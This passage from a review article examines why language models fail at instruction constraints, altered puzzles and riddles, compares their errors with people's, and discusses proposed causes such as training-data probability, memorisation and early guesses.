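The constraints don't cause all of these losses. Almost any edit to a prompt changes whether the model gets some borderline questions right. Because the test includes only questions that the model got right the first time, these changes can only lower its score.

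Qi and colleagues partly controlled for this by rewording maths questions to match the length of the constrained versions without adding constraints. Six models lost 2 to 7 points on the reworded questions, 5.4 on average. The same models lost an average of 10.6 points on the versions with constraints. The first loss is about half the second, though the researchers call it negligible. This suggests that the constraints themselves account for about five points of the loss in maths. The study has no such control for code, where some of the losses are much larger.

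Two other problems inflate the losses. When the researchers checked 200 of the constraints by hand, they found five that the model's original answer didn't meet. At that rate of 2.5%, about 12% of questions would include at least one such constraint, because each question has five. Some of the lost answers were also correct solutions in the wrong form, such as a number without its unit. These were marked as task failures, although they are closer to a broken format instruction.

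When given one constraint at a time, the smaller models kept about 77% of their right answers with a length or keyword constraint, compared with 85% with a constraint on structure. Keyword constraints did the most damage in code, where requiring or banning a term can force a change to the program.

In a further test, the researchers increased the number of required keywords in maths answers from 1 to 16. Eight models met more than 94% of these constraints on average but kept only 84% of their right answers. A benchmark that checked only the keywords would have missed the lost answers.

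### Do models pay too much attention to constraints?

Qi and colleagues suggest that models get problems wrong when given constraints because they attend too much to those constraints. Attention is how a model gives some parts of the earlier text more weight than others when it produces the next token. For each token of an answer, they found the smallest set of earlier tokens that received half of the attention. They then scored the constraints' share of that set relative to their share of the whole text. In seven models working on maths, this score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

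The link between errors and attention to the constraints is only a correlation. A model that is already failing at a problem may attend more to the prompt, so the extra attention could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Harder problems might also produce both more errors and more attention to the constraints.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues count somewhat against the idea that attention to constraints comes at the expense of the maths. They merged a reasoning model's weights with those of a model trained to follow instructions, using a method meant to direct more attention to the instructions. On maths problems with added constraints, the share of answers that met the constraints rose from 25.9% to 35.1%, while maths accuracy barely changed (53.8% before and 54.8% after). If the idea were right, accuracy should have fallen. But merging changes much more than attention,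 so the result doesn't rule the idea out. A better test would raise and lower only the model's attention to the constraints.

### Rewording the instruction

Whether a model follows an instruction can also depend on its phrasing. Huang and colleagues took 200 IFEval prompts and had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each. The small reasoning model from the lyrics example scored 57.9% on the originals and 50.9% on the paraphrases. The score of a similar-sized model trained to follow instructions fell only from 65.7% to 64.2%, and the merged model's score rose from 61.3% to 61.8%.

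Paraphrases can change the meaning, as Thomas and Thomas found with theorems, and GPT-4o may have loosened a few constraints. But all three models answered the same paraphrases, so faulty paraphrases can't easily explain why only one model lost seven points.

The size of that drop is less certain. If each of 200 prompts counted once as a pass or a fail, every score would be a multiple of half a percentage point, but none of the three scores on the originals is. The marking must therefore have been more complicated than Huang and colleagues describe. The merged model also had an advantage, because the researchers had used IFEval prompts to tune the merger. Most importantly, these models have only about 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

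### Inability, forgetting or competition?

A model might break an instruction because it can't follow it, because the instruction has less influence as the answer goes on, or because something else in the task leads it to do something different. None of these experiments was designed to separate the three explanations, and the best explanation seems to differ from error to error.

When a model misses an exact word count, it most likely failed because it couldn't keep count. A model that answers without thinking first has to keep a running total without writing it down. Thinking mode gives it room to plan and count, and tends to help with this constraint. Any of these models can write a short text, so a summary that exceeds a maximum length more likely does so because being brief conflicts with being complete.

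Inability is also the best explanation for letter-counting errors, because models process text as tokens, not as separate letters. Thinking mode again tends to help.

A model can write almost any sentence without a given word, but a banned word may be the most natural one for the topic. When a model uses it anyway, competition between the ban and the task is a more plausible explanation than inability. The evidence for this is indirect. Thinking mode has no consistent effect on whether models avoid forbidden words, and the finding that keyword constraints make code worse covers banned and required words together.

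Format errors also often seem to come from competition, but the instruction competes more with the model's habits than with the task. Song lyrics usually have headings, and headings usually start with a capital. The model that broke the lowercase rule had just restated the rule, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the error. With weaker models and more complicated formats, some errors may also occur because the model can't produce the format. GPT-5 nano scores below the frontier models on every type of constraint in LIFT-Bench, and tables are among its worst.

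There is only weak evidence that models drop constraints late in long answers because they forget them. The instruction stays in the text that the model processes, though its influence could fade. On LIFT-Bench's section constraints, the scores of all nine models in the table differed by at most four points between long and short documents, and four models did slightly better on the long ones. In the maths answers that Qi and colleagues measured, attention to the constraints rose towards the end. Neither result shows where in a document the failures occur. A direct test would put the same constraint on the first section of some documents and the last section of others.

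A model can also follow an instruction that it never mentions in its reasoning, so a missing mention doesn't show that the model forgot. One IFEval prompt asks for a limerick about a student named Hannah, but tells the model to repeat the request word for word first. Neither the small reasoning model nor the merged model mentioned the repetition in its reasoning. The small reasoning model skipped it and wrote its limerick twice, but the merged model repeated the request correctly.

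### A missing comparison with people

Fascendini and colleagues could show that models' errors on altered riddles differ from people's because 100 people had answered riddles from the same set. The instruction experiments compare models only with other models, or with themselves under different conditions. There is therefore less evidence for calling models' failures "inhuman" when they break instructions than when they get altered puzzles wrong.

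People make many of the same kinds of errors. They lose count or let a banned word slip out, and someone typing lyrics in lowercase might well capitalise a heading from habit. A person seems less likely to write the limerick twice instead of repeating the request, but that is a guess about a single answer. When the constraint applies to hidden reasoning, it may not be possible to compare models with people, because nobody can check whether a person is thinking without commas.

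IFEval would be easy to give to people, because the program that marks models' answers could also mark theirs. People should take it twice, once in a single pass without deleting anything and once with time to revise. The single pass would be the fairer comparison for a model with thinking mode off, because the model can't go back and remove a comma.

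## Do people make the same mistakes?

Models sometimes answer an altered puzzle from Unpuzzles with the solution to the original. People also rely on familiar solutions that no longer fit, and psychologists have studied this since the 1940s. Several recent studies compare people and models on the same tasks.

### Water jars

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published the experiments that gave this kind of fixation its name, the Einstellung effect. Participants had to measure out an amount of water with three jars of known sizes. *Mind the Trap*, a study of whether mindfulness practice makes people less rigid, uses problems adapted from his. In ten practice problems, the solution is always to fill jar B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. After that come problems that also have a shorter solution, and finally problems where only the shorter one works. The table shows one of each:

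| Stage | A | B | C | Goal | B − A − 2C | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 31 | 61 | 12 | 6 | 6 | B − A − 2C |
| Shortcut available | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| Old method fails | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C |

After the practice problems, people tend to keep using the long method even when adding two jars would do. When the long method stops working, they take longer to find the solution or never find it, according to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on attention deficit disorder that summarises this research. When researchers asked people to think aloud, those looking for another solution still kept starting with the wrong jar.

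Models show both kinds of behaviour. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the remainders and got the right answer, much like someone who measures out 22 units the long way. Gemini 1.5 Pro used the same method but got the wrong answer.

The similarity has limits, however. The participants had learned their method a few minutes earlier, whereas a model learns a famous solution during training and may have read it thousands of times. People can also tell from the arithmetic when the old method has failed, because 9 is not 6, so they get stuck but don't usually give a wrong answer confidently, whereas a riddle has no such check.

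### A wrong name in a familiar question

The Moses illusion is a closer human counterpart to the altered puzzles. Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer two, often even though they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described the error in 1981, and *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* calls it a "robust classic".

People are more likely to miss a wrong word when it resembles the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) illustrates this with a question about the comic strip featuring Snoopy, a black and white dog. If the question calls him a cat, many people don't notice. They are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse, which is less like a dog.

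When someone changes a word or two in a familiar question, as in an altered puzzle, people give the usual answer even though they know the fact that rules it out.

The typo objection applies to people as well. Someone who answers "two" may have noticed the slip and politely answered the question the speaker meant to ask. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes a test for this that offers "can't be answered" as an option and lets people win or lose money on their choice. The same design would work for models. An altered riddle could include the option "there is no trick here", so that a model that had detected the change would have no reason to answer the original riddle instead.

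Early language models made the same type of error as people, but only once they were capable enough. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) tested them on questions with a false assumption built in. One question invited the answer "Antoni Gaudí" but put the Sagrada Família in the wrong place. When a model missed the false assumption, the researchers reset it and asked separately where the church was, to check that it could give the right location. The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense, while the larger GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time.

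The models didn't resemble people on every illusion. Some sentences, such as "More people have been to Paris than I have," sound acceptable but make no sense. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three illusions of this kind, using the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences. None of the four consistently showed the human pattern, but they still made errors. All these models are several generations old, so the results are only of historical interest.

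### Riddles without a trick

The riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues is the most direct comparison of people and models on altered puzzles. It used 30 pairs, each with a riddle and a version that removes the trick. One riddle asks what you call a fly without wings, and the answer is "a walk". The altered version asks about a fly with wings, and the answer is "a fly". On average, removing the trick lowered accuracy by 34 points for the nine models and raised it by 30 points for the 100 human participants.

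People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. People got about half of the original riddles wrong. They took the question literally in 57.6% of those errors, or 29% of all their answers. In another 21% of their answers, they looked for a trick but found the wrong one.

That 57.6% isn't comparable with the 90.8% of models' errors on altered riddles that came from inventive readings, because the two figures describe different sets of questions. So they don't support the conclusion Fascendini and colleagues draw from them, that models make mistakes of reasoning more often than people do. A fairer comparison uses the altered riddles for both groups. Models got 49.3% of these wrong, so they gave a wrong, inventive answer in about 45% of trials (0.908 × 49.3%). People read these riddles inventively in only 11.6% of trials, and some of those answers may have been right. Models therefore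 made this error at least 3.8 times as often as people, though people sometimes made it too.

To see whether memory was to blame, the researchers used the models' attempts to complete the original riddles from their opening words. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model reproduced almost exactly, next to its accuracy:

| Model | Riddles reproduced | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Drop in points |
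|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |

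The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues report this in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When a model's memory of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. A model that would otherwise have an even chance on either version would have about a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered one.

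This is good evidence that memorizing the original riddle does harm, because the analysis accounts for some models being better overall and some riddles being easier. But memorizing particular riddles isn't the whole explanation. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one riddle almost exactly, though it closely paraphrased many others, and its score still dropped by 23 points. The form of a riddle may be enough to make a model respond as if there were a trick, even if it hasn't memorized the riddle. Memorization also doesn't always lead to mistakes, since Gemini 3.1 Pro memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but was hardly ever misled by the altered versions.

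The experiment's setup limits what it shows about people and models in general. None of the models used thinking mode. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, so a model normally had to answer before writing any reasoning. People had a quiet room, pen and paper, and no time limit, which is a considerable advantage on questions designed to provoke a hasty answer.

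The researchers also changed the scoring after registering their plan, which accepted only one answer to each riddle. When they read the responses, they found that other answers sometimes made sense. For example, the cowboy who arrives and leaves on Sunday might have ridden in just after midnight. They therefore used a more lenient list of answers for the main results. This narrowed the gap between the original and altered riddles, so the change did not exaggerate the result. Under the planned scoring, people got 36.7% of the originals and 77.4% of the altered riddles right, a difference of 41 points instead of 30. The models' gap was also larger under the planned scoring.

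All the human participants came from Princeton University's participant pool, and each answered three original and three altered riddles. Each question got about ten answers, which is enough for the averages but too few to judge a single riddle. A wider sample might do worse on both versions, but its results would have to be very different to reverse the pattern, because the altered questions are easier when taken at face value.

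The experiment leaves out people who already knew a riddle, although their situation is most like the models'. The Moses illusion suggests that such people might often give the answer to the original riddle. Children may resemble the models more than adults do. The researchers point out that children often overuse a newly learned strategy before they learn when it applies.

### Too literal for a joke

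Models often take words too literally, so it would be wrong to say that they generally read too much into a question. *PILAPS* (2026) tests in two languages whether models understand what speakers imply by indirect requests, irony and humour. Taking the words literally was the most common kind of error in 31 of 32 combinations of model and language, and it accounted for more than 84% of the errors for indirect speech and irony.

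People made literal errors too, but in longer dialogues these made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. This was true for all three kinds of implied meaning in both languages. A larger share of literal errors doesn't show that models fail more often overall.

Models give overly inventive answers to altered riddles and take irony too literally. The researchers suggest that models choose the literal option because it is close in meaning to the ironic remark, which may make it stand out. If that is right, both mistakes may happen because models follow something conspicuous, either the form of a riddle or an option that closely matches the speaker's literal words, while people pay more attention to what the speaker means. No experiment has yet tested both mistakes in the same models and people.

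### Likeness in everyday reasoning

The subject matter of an argument affects how people judge it, even when only the logic should count. Psychologists call this a content effect. For example, the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" sounds fine. The flaw is obvious in "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects." Both arguments have the same invalid form, but people tend to accept the one with the believable conclusion.

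*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, a 2022 paper by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, reports the same effect in language models. *CogGym* (2026), a project for comparing human and machine cognition, cites the paper as earlier work. A solver that applied rules of logic regardless of content would get both arguments right, so a model whose answer changes with the subject is not reasoning that way, and neither are most people. People also sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, although they know the rule for telling odd from even.

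In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for content effects in everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with a choice of two endings. In one scene, some coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The coffee isn't on the stove, so the expected answer is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When the scene had a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder". People were also twice as likely to think the table would get wet if someone knocked over an empty teapot than if someone knocked over an empty jar.

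Overall, people chose the expected ending 71% of the time. When the researchers repeated the questions that a second group of 70 people had got wrong, a previous error raised the odds of another nearly fourfold, so people's errors weren't just lapses of attention.

Models tended to go wrong on the same kinds of questions as people. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, matched people most closely. Across 22 combinations of question type and format, the correlation between its scores and people's accuracy was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step. Both Gemma and people did better on questions about compass directions when they concerned a distant city rather than a nearby painting.

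That figure overstates the likeness because it comes from the best-fitting of many models and compares averages over whole types of question. In a further set of scenes where only the object changed, as with the coffee and the stew, the correlation was 0.40, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation (0.40² = 0.16).

Correlation also does not measure the level of performance. Compass questions about nearby objects were hard for both people and the model, but people did slightly better than chance, at 58%. The model strongly favoured the wrong ending, by an average of 7.31 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 1,500 to 1.

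The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 chose the expected ending 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 61% for Gemma. The frontier models differ from people on this task mainly because they make fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer that they could share with people.

Some of the human "errors" may not be errors, though. Someone who mentions turning on a stove probably means that it heats the food, and a stew is more likely to be on a stove than a cup of coffee is. People who answer "warmer" may be interpreting an odd description as an ordinary scene, which would also explain why they give the same answer twice. A model that answers the famous version of an altered puzzle might be excused for the same reason.

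Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that weigh earlier parts of the text. Some heads responded mostly to the objects in a scene, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mostly to relations such as "north of". Switching off the object heads made the models' answers less like people's, while switching off the relation heads made much less difference.

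The researchers take this as a sign that people and models both reason by matching patterns. The experiment supports that for the models, but the only evidence about people is that their answers resemble the models'. Two systems can produce similar answers in different ways, and nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person's brain to check whether people reason as the models do.

### Forgetting digits

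People can repeat a list of about seven digits after seeing it once. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026), the 50 participants averaged 6.88 digits, while all nine models perfectly repeated lists of up to 20. The comparison is unequal because the digits disappear from a person's screen but stay in the text that the model processes, so the model can copy them.

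The models made no errors by themselves, so the researchers told them to act as people with limited memory who sometimes make mistakes. Of the models' wrong lists, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with only 55% of people's. A model would typically copy a long list and change one digit in the middle, such as a 0 to an 8.

People's mistakes also tend to come in runs. After one wrong digit, the next was wrong 71.2% of the time for people and 56.1% for the models. This may be because a person who loses their place gets the following digits wrong too.

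Wang and colleagues brought a model's scores closer to human scores by forcing it to work from a summary with no more than four entries. But its errors then followed another unusual pattern. The model often gave only the beginning of the list, and after a wrong digit, it got the next one wrong 94.1% of the time.

These are differences between real and pretended forgetting. They show that models are poor at imitating human errors, which matters to anyone who wants to use them as stand-ins for students, but not how models go wrong when asked for correct answers.

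People also tend to know when they are unsure. *CogBattery* (2026) compares models with published results from human experiments, and it found that the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers did about as well as human confidence, so they contained information that the stated confidence didn't reflect. When the models could bet on their answers, most chose the same wager every time. This suggests that a model is less likely than a person to say it is guessing when its answer is wrong.

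### Mistakes in maths exams

Models' mathematical errors seem to be more uniform than people's. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 student answers to 14 high-school exam problems and had various models write another 224. They converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar content lie close together, and looked for clusters.

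One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each passage, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its own cluster and *b* its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A passage scores 0.5 if it is twice as far from the nearest other cluster as from its own. A score near 0 means the clusters overlap. The average score was 0.518 for the models' errors and 0.334 for the students'.

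The models' errors fitted best into 27 small, tight clusters, and the students' errors into six broad ones. The models seem to have repeated many particular mistakes almost exactly, while students who made the same general mistake varied in how they made it.

Part of this probably comes from how the researchers collected the answers. The student answers came from real exams, but the models were told to write as a student would. The researchers also drew several solutions from each model, and one writer's mistakes are likely to resemble each other. A fairer comparison would ask the models to solve the problems correctly and take only one answer from each. That would need far more models than anyone has, unless the researchers instead compared each model's solutions with several exams by the same student.

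There is some independent evidence that the students' errors differ in kind from the models'. When Gemini 3 Pro graded the solutions, its grades were off by at least two points for 28.7% of the students' answers but only 12.8% of the models'. Two human graders never disagreed by that much on a sample of 50 student answers. The students' untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main reason. Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a standard style, and Gemini's grades for 88.9% of them were still off by at least two points. However, the study used only 14 problems, all from high-school exams, so the result may not hold for mathematics in general.

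### The same mistakes in grid puzzles

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which wrong rule each person or model had followed, whereas studies of this kind usually compare how often people and models fail. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

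In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People often make the rightmost shape red instead. Their mistaken rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so they probably settled on it before checking it against all the examples.

The researchers automated the search for such rules. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle, and a language model proposed small edits until the program produced the same wrong grid as the solver. This worked for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and its settings. The other errors may follow no simple rule, or one too different from the right rule for this method to find.

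People's and models' explained errors had much in common. Both groups tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one, and often found rules that fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both groups was relying on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This made up 45% of people's explained errors and 43% to 64% of the models'.

These categories are broad, so two errors can share one and still look quite different. LeGris and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to tell from the edited program whether a person or a model had made the error. They measured the result with ROC-AUC, which one can understand by picking one human error and one model error on the same puzzle. The classifier gives each a score for how likely it is to come from a model. The ROC-AUC is the chance that the model's error gets the higher score:

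ROC-AUC = P(score of model's error > score of person's error)

A classifier that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

| Errors compared with people's | Accuracy on the puzzles | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | – | 0.65–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low and medium reasoning effort | 25% and 51% | 0.68–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 |

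The ranges cover three types of classifier. With all the models together, a classifier put the two errors in the right order about two-thirds of the time. People solve about 60% of these puzzles on a single attempt, and for the two setups that solved more than that, the classifiers weren't reliably better than guessing.

A strong model can fail less often than people and still make humanlike mistakes when it fails, so this result doesn't contradict the study of everyday scenes, where the better models were less like people. Each scene offered only two endings, so that study compared which questions people and models got wrong, and a strong model got few wrong. The classifier study used only puzzles that both people and models had failed, and tested whether their wrong answers looked different.

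However, a low ROC-AUC is weak evidence that people and models make similar mistakes. The classifiers used only counts of the operations added or removed by the edits, and a better description of the errors might make the two groups easier to tell apart. Even these counts showed small differences. Extra arithmetic appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10% to 16% of the models'. People more often left out a drawing or colouring step, in about 12% of their errors compared with 2% to 9% of the models'.

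The comparison also covers only the 56 of 400 puzzles on which people and every model setup made at least one error. Across all 400 puzzles, people and models mostly failed on different ones, so the comparison leaves out the puzzles where they are least alike. Language models both proposed the edits and sorted the errors into categories. When the researchers tested the whole procedure on artificial errors of known types, it assigned the right category between 65% and 76% of the time.

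### Which results meet the tests?

Of the three tests of an inhuman failure, the difficulty test concerns which items a solver fails, the wrong-answer test what kind of error it makes, and the change test how it responds to an edit. The studies that compared people with models come out as follows:

| Study | Difficulty test | Wrong-answer test | Change test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered riddles | Met on average | Met on average | Met on average |
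| Implied meaning | Not tested | Not met: same kind of error, larger share | Not tested |
| Everyday scenes | Not met by the closest models | Can't tell, with only two endings | Mostly not met |
| Lists of digits | Not met: no unprompted errors | Met only when models imitate people | Not tested |
| Exam maths | Not tested | Weak evidence that it is met | Not tested |
| Grid puzzles | Partly met | Mostly not met | Not tested |

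Only the riddle experiment meets all three tests. Even there, Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, because it did slightly better than people on the altered riddles. The questions about unstated conditions, such as the car wash question, don't fit in the table because the researchers chose final pairs that their human raters found easy.

The grid puzzles only partly meet the difficulty test. Models and people tend to fail on different puzzles, but the test also requires that some of the puzzles models fail be easy for people. The weak overall agreement between models and people doesn't show how many are.

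The verdict on the riddles could change with a different human group. An experiment could teach people the original riddles, wait a few weeks and then give them the altered ones among other questions. If they missed the changes, as most people do with the question about Moses, the models' error would fail the wrong-answer test. It would be an ordinary human mistake, although the models have read far more riddles than any person.

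## What produces these failures?

Researchers have proposed several causes for these failures, and more than one could contribute to a single wrong answer. The evidence for a proposed cause is strongest when an experiment changes only that factor and the errors change. Correlations are weaker evidence. If models fail more often on rare tasks, for example, the rarity may cause the failures, or rare tasks may be harder in some other way.

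### Probable answers

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, a process called autoregression, and some text is far more common than other text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this training should affect a model's answers even in tasks where probability is irrelevant.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Given some input, a system trained on prediction should favour the output for which this product is largest:

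P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If a task has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so how common those answers are shouldn't matter. But a trained model only estimates that factor, so it gives some wrong answers a small probability. Suppose the right answer fits nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times as common. The wrong answer is then about eleven times as likely (100/9 ≈ 11). McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave somewhat as if they carried out this calculation.

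They tested the idea on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Shifts of 2 and 3 are about equally easy to undo, but people don't use them equally often. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded the same 100 sentences at every shift from 1 to 25:

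| Shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | Below 3% |

Its wrong answers could be fluent. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With the shift fixed at 13, it fell from 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 13% when it was a jumbled one such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Improbable inputs lowered accuracy less. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences, it got 21% of the ordinary ones right and 11% of the improbable ones.

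The researchers chose the sentences, so they directly controlled how probable the answer was. But nobody outside OpenAI controls how often each shift appeared in GPT-4's training data, so they estimated these frequencies by counting examples in C4, a public collection of web text. The counts don't fully match GPT-4's performance, since 13 is by far the most common shift in C4 but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.

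Sorting helps test whether rare tasks are simply harder. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in C4. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%. If sorting backwards were harder in itself, GPT-4 should have scored much lower on descending numbers too.

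Training a model to reason weakened the effect but didn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It did about equally well on common and rare tasks, but many of its scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. On a harder sorting test that used only words beginning with "i", alphabetical order was again easier than reverse order. The model also formed acronyms from words' second letters almost perfectly (99.9%), but used far more tokens on them than on ordinary acronyms. These 2024 results don't show how large the effect is in current models.

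An altered puzzle resembles a famous one but has an uncommon answer, so this account predicts that models will often give the stored answer instead. It also complicates the idea that models are correcting typos. In training text, the usual answer nearly always follows a passage that closely matches a famous puzzle, even when the passage contains mistakes. A model could therefore learn to ignore small differences without estimating what the asker meant. The account is less able to explain answers that fit neither version of a puzzle, such as the eleven socks.

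### Recall and reasoning

A model that has often read a puzzle can recall the solution, work it out, or do some of each. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) examined both recall and reasoning with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knights." Exactly one of them is a knight, whether Ann's remark is true or false. Bob's remark is false, so he is the knave. If he says "We are not both knights" instead, his remark is true and the answer is reversed.

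The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini further on puzzles of this kind, with 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from three to eight. In one version, the models learned only from questions and answers, without any working. The researchers then changed the training puzzles and calculated a memorisation score, which is high if a model solves a puzzle but doesn't consistently solve changed versions of it. The trained models had high scores, which were higher when the change affected the logic, as Bob's "not" does, than when it affected only the wording. But training on puzzles with one number of people usually also improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers.

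The models thus memorised puzzles and got better at reasoning in the same training. Since a model can evidently do both, signs of one aren't evidence against the other. The Unpuzzles results therefore don't justify Malek and colleagues' conclusion that models mimic their training data "rather than performing true reasoning".

A high memorisation score also doesn't show that remembering a puzzle does any harm. Suppose a model solves 30% of puzzles before training, and afterwards solves all of the training puzzles and 60% of the changed ones. The 40-point gap would count as heavy memorisation, yet the model's accuracy on changed puzzles would have doubled. Recall causes errors on changed puzzles only if it lowers accuracy below what the model would have achieved without seeing the originals.

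In the riddle experiment, the link between memory and errors is only a correlation. The football-fan versions of the altered puzzles come closer to showing that memory causes the errors, because all nine models did better once the familiar text was gone. To settle the question, researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, removing the famous puzzles for one of them, and then test both on the altered versions.

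### Early guesses

A reasoning model may favour an answer before it has written any reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making models skip their reasoning and answer immediately, 64 times per question. These immediate answers were often wrong. DeepSeek-R1's most frequent immediate answer was right for 3.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while its answers after reasoning were right for 76.7%.

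The reasoning tended to be longer when a guess was further from the eventual answer. In the main comparisons, across three models and three tasks, questions with worse guesses took 21% to 43% more tokens. To find out whether the guess was responsible, Dang and colleagues planted new guesses in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They chose 500 questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, on which the model's guesses were close to its reasoned answers, and trained it on statements that gave wrong counts. For 500 questions on which its guesses were far off, they trained it on correct counts. In each case, a control model was trained on statements about other words.

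| | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count planted | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Control | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Correct count planted | 412.1 | 76.6% |
| Control | 600.8 | 67.0% |

With 500 questions, a six-point drop would seldom occur by chance, so the planted guesses probably caused some of the errors. A planted count is in effect a stored answer, and this is one of the few experiments in which researchers created such an answer themselves. The harm was modest, though, since the model still got five out of six questions right after learning a false answer to every question in the group.

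In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model's reasoning first reached an answer. This shortened the rest of the reasoning by 31% to 53%, depending on the task. Accuracy on letter counting fell by less than a percentage point, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, or three more problems out of 30. Dang and colleagues infer that the guess returns when the model attends to the question again. They support this with the finding that attention to the question rose more than fourfold when the model began to reconsider an answer.

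However, deleting the question from an altered puzzle would remove the edit as well as the guess, and the model might need to reread the edit. The study measured wasted reasoning on ordinary questions, so it doesn't show whether rereading the question helps or harms when the wording has changed.

It is also unclear how early a model settles on its answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of the reasoning pointed to a wrong answer, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. This doesn't show that the first step caused the failure, because the question may simply have been too hard for the model.

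*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted a model's reasoning after each step and asked for an answer. Of the trials that ended correctly, only 3.5% already had the right answer after one step. In another test, the prompt included progressively more steps from a correct chain of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 5% with one, 27% with two, 53% with three, 77% with four and 99% with the whole chain.

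Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models first make temporary guesses, then switch to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% and barely affected the results. This is compatible with the interruption experiment if answers usually form partway through. Neither result suggests that the first guess normally decides the outcome. Altered puzzles could be an exception, because the first guess there is a well-learned answer rather than a rough estimate. But Jang and colleagues found that models often began by reasoning about the altered problem and drifted towards the original later, so the error doesn't always arise at the start.

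### The first word of the reasoning

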